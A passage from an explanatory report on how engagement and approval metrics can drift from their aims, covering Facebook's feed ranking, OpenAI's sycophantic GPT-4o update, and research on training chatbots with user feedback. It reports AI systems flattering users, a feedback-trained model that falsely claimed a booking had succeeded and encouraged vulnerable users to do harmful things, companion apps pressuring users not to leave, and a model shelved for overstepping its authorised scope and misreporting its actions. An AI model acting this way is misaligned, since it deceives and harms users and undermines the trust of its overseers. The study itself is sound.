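Reshares particularly concerned researchers inside Facebook, who wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". They later focused on downstream MSI, a part of the algorithm that moved a post up a user's feed if people further along the chain of reshares seemed likely to share or comment on it.

For example, suppose Ana has a 2% chance of writing a significant comment on a post. Her comment has an expected value of 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points. She also has a 5% chance of resharing the post, which would lead her friends to write ten significant comments. Those comments have an expected value of 0.05 × 300 = 15 points, or 25 times as much. Facebook's models were far more complicated, but the example shows how a post could rank high in Ana's feed mainly because of how other people would react to it.

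Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for posts on civic and health topics reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. The change relied on software to identify civic posts. In *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, a leaked planning note, Facebook staff acknowledged that the software missed many of these posts in countries at risk of violence. They planned a month-long test in those countries of three ways to slow harmful content, including removing downstream MSI for shares from all posts.

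In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed the broader change to Zuckerberg. In her memo about the meeting, quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Stepanov wrote that he was open to testing the idea, but with a condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." Downstream MSI was meant to generate more comments and shares, so removing it could easily lower MSI. Under this condition, Facebook could therefore reject a fix for suspected problems with MSI because the fix lowered MSI.

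In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. It later demoted news and politics much more widely. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that reactions to posts from 40 news organisations fell by 78% over those years, while reactions to non-news pages rose. The company, now called Meta, reversed course in 2025.

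### The angry reaction

Facebook introduced five emoji reactions in 2016, and from 2017 its algorithm counted each one as five likes. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that the company reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and signals a stronger feeling. One employee warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that it was possible.

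In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction to that of four likes. The following year, its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed giving the emojis different weights, but the company decided against ranking one emotion above another. Employees had argued that anger is a core human emotion and may be essential to protest movements. The angry reaction was also an ambiguous signal. Zuckerberg had once told a user that it could express dislike, although using it would lead Facebook to show more similar posts.

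In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes, and in September it cut "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Its data scientists then found that users were getting less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. The steady activity suggests that Facebook's years of hesitation had protected very little engagement. Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments in the same overhaul, so the change to "angry" may not account for all of the improvement.

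Some critics thought the press coverage was unfair. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* complains that the Washington Post's headline suggested Facebook had singled out anger, when all five new reactions had the same weight of five points. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that people used "love" some 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", which gave it far more influence. A 2020 document gives weekly counts of 11 billion for "love" and 429 million for "angry".

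The critics are right that Facebook did not set out to promote anger, and that anger supplied a small share of all points. But a feed ranks individual posts, and angry reactions were concentrated on certain kinds of posts. A false story with 1,000 angry reactions gained 5,000 points, regardless of how many hearts other posts received.

### Facebook's defence

Facebook's spokespeople replied that the ranking change did not cause the world's divisions. They said polarisation in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed and, in a statement carried by CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*, that it was falling in some countries where Facebook use had increased. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who blames MSI for national polarisation. Shaw also cites a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues in which reshared posts had no detectable short-run effect on political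 beliefs. But Facebook's own researchers were making the narrower claim that the formula rewarded publishers and parties for hostile content, which can be true even if no voter's beliefs change.

*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) found that the political share of users' feeds rose after the MSI update, an effect it describes as "immediate, massive, and sustained". Another study, described in Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, found that shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties, though the researchers said they could not establish the cause. Meta responded that MSI cannot have helped political pages because it reduced public content, but politics could still make up a larger share of the posts that remained.

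The best evidence for MSI is an internal memo, which reported that posts shared by close contacts were more trustworthy and that users found them more meaningful. This fits the survey of 69,000 people, who said that the person they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction. Showing people more posts from their friends seems to have been a good idea, but the large rewards for comments and reshares caused most of the harm.

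### Drift or design error?

Several of the faults were present at launch. The formula did not distinguish arguments from other conversations. The surveys behind it asked about feedback, and the internal note does not mention the content of posts or comments. Many respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added earned 30 points. The weight on angry reactions was another early fault. An employee had spotted the danger early, and later research found that users consistently disliked receiving them. Facebook had also set no upper limit on a post's ranking score. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that a few posts scored as high as a billion, so the usual penalty of halving the score left them at the top of the feed.

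The metric drifted when publishers and political parties changed what they posted. As more of them courted arguments to gain reach, comments became a weaker sign of friendly conversation. Facebook could have foreseen this, but its pre-launch tests could hardly have measured it, because the company tried three versions of MSI on subsets of users, and a newspaper or party does not change its whole output for a small fraction of its audience.

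The evidence of drift is clearest for Facebook's commercial aim. Ranking by MSI increased daily use in 2018, but by early 2019 it was no longer an effective way to increase sessions. The evidence of drift away from users' wellbeing is weaker. People were already reporting worse feeds in the summer of 2018, and no published document shows an earlier period when higher MSI scores went with greater wellbeing. To test for this drift, Facebook would have needed to keep some users off MSI ranking for a long time and regularly survey both groups, much as it kept some users off its safety measures to test whether they worked.

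## What happened when ChatGPT was tuned on user approval?

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. AI researchers use this term for a model that flatters users or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. The effect appeared as soon as the update was live because OpenAI had used approval to shape the answers themselves. By contrast, Facebook's formula could only choose among posts that people had written, and publishers took months to adapt to it.

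### How approval entered the training

OpenAI's post-mortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explains how the company updates its models. Engineers take a model already trained on large amounts of data and train it further on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, which favours responses that score highly on a set of reward signals. These signals cover, among other things, whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

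The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. The company believes its changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The post gives no weights, but invented numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose a user shares a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. On the main signal alone, the frank answer leads by 0.2. If approval gets 30% of the weight, the totals are:

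frank: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

flattering: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69

Training still favours the frank answer, but only slightly. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations. If memory made the praise more personal and raised its approval score to 1.0, the flattering answer would total 0.72 and training would favour it instead. Without the approval signal, the same change to memory would have made no difference. OpenAI suspected an interaction of this general kind, because each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. It found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

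User approval was probably already part of ChatGPT's training before the April update, which seems to have given it more influence. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs ratings as a regular part of how the company teaches its models, and says that in this update "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

The ratings may also have drifted. OpenAI wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. As described earlier, this kind of new use makes ratings less reliable. But the company published no figures on how well thumbs ratings had previously tracked the quality of answers, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem was drift and how much was a poor choice of training signal.

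### The checks before launch

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it examined | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Responses to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good results |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No specific results |
| Expert "vibe checks" | Staff's own conversations with the model | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
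| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of OpenAI's launch checks measured sycophancy. The Model Spec discouraged it, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had reached the launch process. OpenAI did have tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress and seldom to stop a launch. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that the rival developer Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

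According to the Times, engineers made many versions of the update and sent a handful with the best intelligence and safety scores to A/B testing. A version that staff called HH won. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. This was weaker evidence of improvement than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs ratings and then counted thumbs ratings in the test. A model that had learned to please people would do well whether or not its advice had improved.

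HH did worse in the vibe check, where Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. However, three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never reached the formal review, but the warning is much more specific in the Times account.

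OpenAI then put test users' good responses ahead of some experts' impressions and launched HH, a decision it later called wrong. The reviewers had data on how much people liked HH, but none on how much it flattered them.

### Release and rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) recounts a more worrying case, in which a user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them.

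By Sunday the company had decided the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's explanation for why test users liked HH is that short-term feedback missed how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A compliment may please someone at first but irritate them by the tenth time. Alternatively, most users may have kept liking HH, since people who complain on social media are not a random sample. In that case, the A/B test measured approval correctly, and the mistake was to treat approval as a sign that the answers were good for users.

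The rollback restored GG, a version from late March that OpenAI described as more balanced. Yet the chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding. This complicates the official explanation, because if GG was already sycophantic, the signal added in April cannot be the whole cause. The company would also have missed the problem at least once before. A/B tests might not have caught it either, because comparing a new model with one that already flatters people can reveal only additional flattery.

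The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. HH was live for only a few days, so it cannot explain crises that developed over weeks or months under other versions. These cases also cannot show how common such crises are or how many the tuning caused.

### Return visits and "healthy engagement"

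In early 2023, two years before HH, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, told the Times that this was controversial among staff, who had previously judged their work by whether a demonstration impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which users came back daily or weekly had become an important metric.

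Staff used return visits to help choose between finished versions of the model. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reports that return visits also served as a reward signal in training, but selection alone can produce an exploitative product, as with the video designs described earlier.

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and pays attention to return visits because they show the product is useful enough to come back to. Microsoft's Bing researchers used much the same reasoning when they chose sessions per user as their main metric. That reasoning works well for a search engine, because people mostly visit one to find something. But someone might return to a chatbot because it fixed their spreadsheet or because it takes their side in every argument, and a return rate counts both. OpenAI had reason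 to be careful with return rates, since its own research with MIT had found the worst average outcomes among the heaviest users.

In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling all employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. According to four employees, he wrote that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Daily return was one of the measures on which HH had won its A/B test, so OpenAI's teams were again under pressure to improve a number that flattery could raise. Better answers could raise daily use too, and the target does not prove that anyone weakened a safeguard to reach it.

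### What OpenAI changed

In its May 2025 post-mortem, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let more volunteers try some models before release.

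The first major test of these promises was GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, staff scored GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic responses became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

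These are large improvements, but OpenAI had also made the sycophancy score a training target. A model trained this way may learn to avoid the flattery that the scorer recognises and keep subtler forms. Georgetown Law had relayed experts' warnings about more skilful sycophancy eight days before OpenAI published the card, and pointed out that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify its fixes.

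Some users found GPT-5 cold. Later in August, OpenAI made it warmer by adding phrases such as "Good question" and "Great start", and reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Futurism objected in *Leave 4o Alone* that the company had not explained how this praise differed from sycophancy.

By 2026, OpenAI's published tests covered more of the harms that people had associated with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, has no section on sycophancy, but it reports results from long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. On deliberately difficult self-harm cases, 90.1% of messages from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the new models, complied with OpenAI's policies, compared with 96.7% for the previous default model, so the new model's failure rate was three times as high.

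OpenAI launched the update anyway because online experiments had not shown an increase in undesirable responses, and it committed to investigating the disagreement. As with HH, a good result with real users outweighed a warning from another test. The evidence was better this time, because the online experiments measured harmful responses directly rather than whether people liked the model. Even so, the case shows how much discretion the 2025 promise left to the company.

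Behaviour tests have since carried more weight in decisions about other models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, describes alignment evaluations that could block even internal use of the model. Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the October release of the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was meant for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

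Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, attributes the details to OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain. The model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its actions. Deception was on the list of blocking concerns from May 2025, so the cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will now give up a release over a model's behaviour. Neither evaluation concerned flattery, however, and OpenAI has yet to show publicly that it would hold back a popular model for agreeing with users too much. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

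### A proxy based on return within six hours

Other developers also select chatbots by whether people come back. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that predicts how a change to a conversational assistant will affect engagement before any user sees it. Meta can run only a limited number of A/B tests, and each takes seven days to produce a result, so its teams want to know which changes are worth testing.

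The researchers trained a classifier on logged conversations to estimate, from a conversation and the assistant's response, whether the user will start a new session within six hours. To evaluate a candidate assistant, they have it respond to 4,832 fixed test cases, average the classifier's scores, and compare that average with the current assistant's. A formula then uses the difference and other information, such as whether the candidate belongs to a higher or lower tier of model, to predict the change in engagement over seven days.

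The main test covered 113 comparisons from eight experiments that ran after the researchers had fixed the formula. The system made 75 definite predictions. The experiments found a significant change in the predicted direction for 58 of them and no significant change for the other 17. The system never predicted the wrong direction, and it missed only 10 of the 68 significant changes.

The classifier alone did much worse. It predicted the wrong direction in 31 of the 35 comparisons between models from different tiers, though it made no such errors within a tier. Its score was moderately useful for comparing similar models but misleading across tiers, and Meta could discover this only because it had experiments to check the score against. The full formula corrected the error, but its advantage over the classifier was uncertain within a tier, and Meta mostly uses the system to choose between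 models in the same tier.

Li and colleagues state that the system's target is not user welfare. People may return within six hours because the assistant helped or because it didn't, and the metric does not distinguish between the two. Tuning an assistant to increase these returns could reward needlessly long interactions. Li and colleagues say Meta uses the proxy only to decide which candidates to test first, and never as a launch criterion.

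That restriction is sensible, but the proxy still has influence. An assistant that solves a problem in one visit may score badly and never reach an experiment, and the researchers acknowledge that screening could discard candidates that would have helped users. Candidates that pass the screening then go through an A/B test, which measures engagement again. Unless the human reviewers look for it, this process would not reveal that people were coming back for the wrong reasons.

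## Does rewarding engagement or approval cause manipulation?

Rewarding return visits or thumbs-up ratings can harm people through manipulation only if three conditions hold. Users have to respond to manipulation-like behaviour with the approval or extra use that the metric counts. An optimiser, which can be a training algorithm or a team that keeps the winners of its A/B tests, has to learn the behaviour from that reward. And people have to end up worse off. There is good evidence for the first condition. Most of the evidence for the second comes from simulations, and the evidence for the third is mixed.

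### Do users reward it?

People tend to prefer a chatbot that takes their side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions either as justified or as unjustified. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the agreeable version rated its answers 0.46 points higher and their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher, differences of 9% and 13%. They also trusted it more, and described their chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the other group did.

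An experiment produced the same two percentages when 804 people read a written dispute and a single AI reply. A later version of the paper, published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 participants.

The live experiment compared a chatbot that always supports the user with one that always finds fault. It had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference in results may come from users disliking the critical one. The agreeable chatbot was at least realistic. Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 widely used models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

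Ratings from ordinary use show a similar preference. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Anthropic, examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of the company's chatbot Claude had rated. A classifier assessed the conversations for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", meaning that the chatbot could distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that depend on their values. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of these kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

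The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that harm had actually occurred. The share of thumbs-up was still above average when users had adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their own values, often by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Users seem to give lower ratings only when they notice the harm. The data cannot show how the same users would have rated a different answer, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

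Users can also reward a tactic they dislike. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user 200 times per app, each time chatting for four exchanges and then saying it was leaving. Five of the apps used emotional pressure in an average of 37% of their replies to the goodbye, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

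The researchers then tested such replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants chatted with a purpose-built companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or stay. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies, with the neutral reply made plainer, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
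|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Role-played grabbing of the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving early | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Plea not to be abandoned | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics increased engagement, and enjoyment explained none of the increases. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while anger made people send more messages without staying longer. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the person again said they wanted to leave.

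A company that measured only session length would therefore favour all of these tactics. If it measured retention over several months, it might reject the arm-grabbing and the pleading, assuming people act on what they told researchers about a fictional app. But it would probably keep the "one more thing" reply, which increased engagement the most and had no significant effect on the intention to quit. Participants still rated that reply as more manipulative than a neutral one.

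### The case for trusting approval and return visits

This doesn't mean that approval is usually a bad sign. Sharma and colleagues studied a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. About 40% concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. People can test code before they rate it, so flattery has little effect on their ratings.

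The low ratings from users with regrets suggest that people also punish manipulation when they recognise it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed that a chatbot was flattering them and then used it only for practical tasks. Even a return visit to a companion app can be a good sign, since De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier research in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness.

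The defence works well when a company compares two very different models. If most thumbs-up come from people whose problem has been solved, the model with the higher ratings will usually be the more useful one. The defence is weaker when both models are competent, because the remaining differences in ratings may come from the minority of conversations in which approval and usefulness diverge. This is similar to the case described earlier of a team that has used up its good ideas.

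That minority can be a small share and still include many people. In the December sample, 0.076% of conversations had severe potential for distorting beliefs. Sharma and colleagues point out that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind.

### Do optimisers learn it?

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the second link directly, though with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, it talked to users played by another language model, which gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings before the next round.

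Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give a thumbs-down if the assistant admitted it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them, so the model learned to give those replies.

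Not everyone in a therapy-like conversation would reward bad advice, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, as few as 2% of whom rewarded it. The model learned to recognise those users from the information it had about them and to encourage only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Invented numbers show why training would favour this. Suppose frank advice gets approval from 80% of ordinary users and 30% of vulnerable ones, while encouragement gets it from 20% and 90%. With 2% of users vulnerable, the average approval is:

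frank with everyone: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.790

encouraging with everyone: 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.214

encouraging only with vulnerable users: 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802

A model does best by being frank if it cannot tell users apart, but if it can, it gains another 1.2 percentage points by exploiting the vulnerable ones. A company's dashboard would show this as a slight improvement, and 98% of users would see no change in the model.

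Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem either. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the training mix, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying and learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

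These experiments are now more useful as a demonstration than as a guide to current products. The largest model Williams and colleagues tested had 27 billion parameters, and developers have since changed their training methods. The researchers considered their simulated feedback plausible only for certain minorities of users and called one of their four settings unrealistic. They expected more manipulation in conversations of up to ten steps but found no significant increase, which they attributed to unstable training.

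Later work has found similar effects with other simulated audiences. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to compete for an audience's attention, and in a social media setting a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. An increase can be large in percentage terms because the starting level is low. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues with human evaluators. Training on feedback made a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers were right. This result from real people supports the second link, but the experiment used factual and coding questions, where flattery and emotional pressure matter less.

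Sharma and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they tested one of Anthropic's own training signals, a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Developers often train preference models to predict which answers people will prefer, then use the scores as a reward signal. The researchers wrote 360 prompts likely to draw disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose the best from samples of increasing size. If the model favoured disempowering answers, their share of its choices would have risen as the samples grew, but it hardly changed in either direction.

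The preference in users' raw ratings did not carry over strongly into this signal, although the signal did not correct for it either. The classifier that labelled the answers was noisy, and picking the best of 32 answers optimises much less than a full training run. Still, the result suggests that the second link depends on how a company turns approval into a reward, and that combining aims can weaken the incentive.

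Evidence from real products is hard to interpret because companies change several things at once. The best-known example is ChatGPT's 2025 update, whose flattery OpenAI could not attribute to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes a broader problem in research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training on people's preferences. Several studies had found more sycophancy after RLHF, but they were mostly observational and often could not establish whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or the combination was responsible.

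It is similarly unclear whether the companion apps' replies to goodbyes come from tuning on engagement. A possessive character could also behave this way because someone wrote it to be possessive, and on three of the apps De Freitas and colleagues chatted with popular characters picked at random. Flourish shows that a companion app doesn't have to try to keep users from leaving, but it differs from the other apps in too many ways to show that their business model causes the behaviour.

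### Are people worse off?

In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot were 1.03 points (25%) more certain that they had been in the right, on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points (10%) less willing to apologise or make amends. The differences were larger in the experiment with written disputes, at 62% and 28%. The agreeable replies may have had these effects because they mentioned the other person and that person's perspective less often.

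Whether this counts as harm depends on who was at fault. In the live experiment, the researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. In the written disputes, Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, but participants only imagined being that person. Both experiments measured intentions straight after one conversation or reply, not whether anyone later apologised.

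*The Company You Keep* (2026) cites two other experiments consistent with this. In one, sycophancy made people less likely to correct misconceptions, and in the other, it inflated their opinion of themselves.

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of harm in the 1.5 million conversations from December. In about 720 (0.048%), the user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 270 or so (0.018%), the user had done something against their own values. The researchers regard these figures as a lower bound, because people who come to harm may never go back and tell the chatbot. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of these people would have reached the same belief by talking to a friend or searching the web.

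It also matters whether a manipulative message works. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes how often a model uses manipulative techniques (its propensity) from how much it changes what people believe and do (its efficacy). The paper measures both in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, with real stakes for the participants. A model could use manipulative techniques often but with little effect, and a count of its manipulative messages would then overstate the harm.

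Repeated use is not good evidence of benefit. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained conversation with AI (Kirk and colleagues; Luettgau and colleagues), and neither found a discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing. This weakens the argument that people keep coming back because the product is good for them, though it doesn't show that the product harms them.

### What the feed experiments found

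Social media feeds offer larger experiments with real users. Guess and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known one during the 2020 US election, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. They moved a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. This evidence suggests that Meta's algorithms were increasing engagement without making people's politics more extreme.

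The chronological feed showed people more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources than the algorithmic feed did on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The effects of these changes could have cancelled out. *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* (Garcia, 2023), a commentary on this study and three related ones, concluded that they show the limits of trying to reduce polarisation by changing feeds.

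Researchers have since questioned how much the null result rules out. Some worry about studies that depend on a platform's cooperation, and a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling the researchers. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest that an algorithm might change people in ways that last after it is switched off. If so, an experiment that only switches it off would find no effect.

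To test this, Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment without X's involvement. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 active US users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could test the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

| Outcome, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
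|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | No significant change |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | No significant change | No significant change |
| Wellbeing | No significant change | No significant change |

Switching the algorithm on moved political views by about an eighth of a standard deviation. For example, negative views of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky were 7.4 percentage points more common among people who switched to the algorithmic feed. Switching it off had no comparable effect in the other direction. The researchers think this is because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the switch to a chronological feed.

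This asymmetry may explain the null result at Meta, but it may also have arisen because people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment react differently to an algorithm. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, though they could not rule out differences in personality.

The study is also weaker evidence about engagement metrics than it first appears. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, as ranking by engagement would produce. But the experiment switched the whole algorithm on or off, so it cannot show whether the engagement targets or something else in X's design caused the conservative tilt. A change of political opinion is also not harmful in itself. It would be manipulation-like if users would, on reflection, reject the influence,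 but the researchers did not ask them.

Seven weeks is long for an experiment of this kind but short for a change in someone's friendships, habits or party loyalty, and the chatbot experiments were much shorter. A half-point drop in willingness to apologise could fade by the next morning, or it could recur with every quarrel and eventually end a friendship. To find out, researchers would have to train one chatbot on its users' approval and another without it, randomly assign people to them, and follow those people for a year or more, which none of these studies did.

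## Can long experiments show that a metric has stopped tracking its aim?

Long experiments can show that a metric has stopped tracking its aim if the aim is something a company can count, such as whether people still use the product a year later. Platforms have enough users and records to run these experiments. Sigerson and colleagues report that at least seven platforms have run tests of a single feature for three months or longer.

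### How a long-run holdout works

Suppose a new ranking system raised clicks in a two-week test, and the company wants to know whether the gain will last. It can run a long-run holdout as follows:

1. Before launch, choose a random group of users to stay on the old ranking while everyone else moves to the new one.
2. Keep each person in the same group for the whole period, even if they stop visiting.
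3. Compare the groups' clicks in the first weeks, and their days of use in the twelfth month.
4. Move everyone to the version that did better.

The second step matters because, as noted earlier, a study that follows users over time has to include those who leave.

Holdouts need a lot of people. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the sample-size formula given earlier reduces to:

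n per group ≈ 16 × variance / effect²

A few heavy users account for much of the activity on most platforms, so the standard deviation of use can exceed the mean. Suppose it is 1.5 times the mean, and the company wants to detect a change of 0.4%. With the mean set to 1, the variance is 2.25 and the effect is 0.004:

n ≈ 16 × 2.25 / 0.004² = 2,250,000

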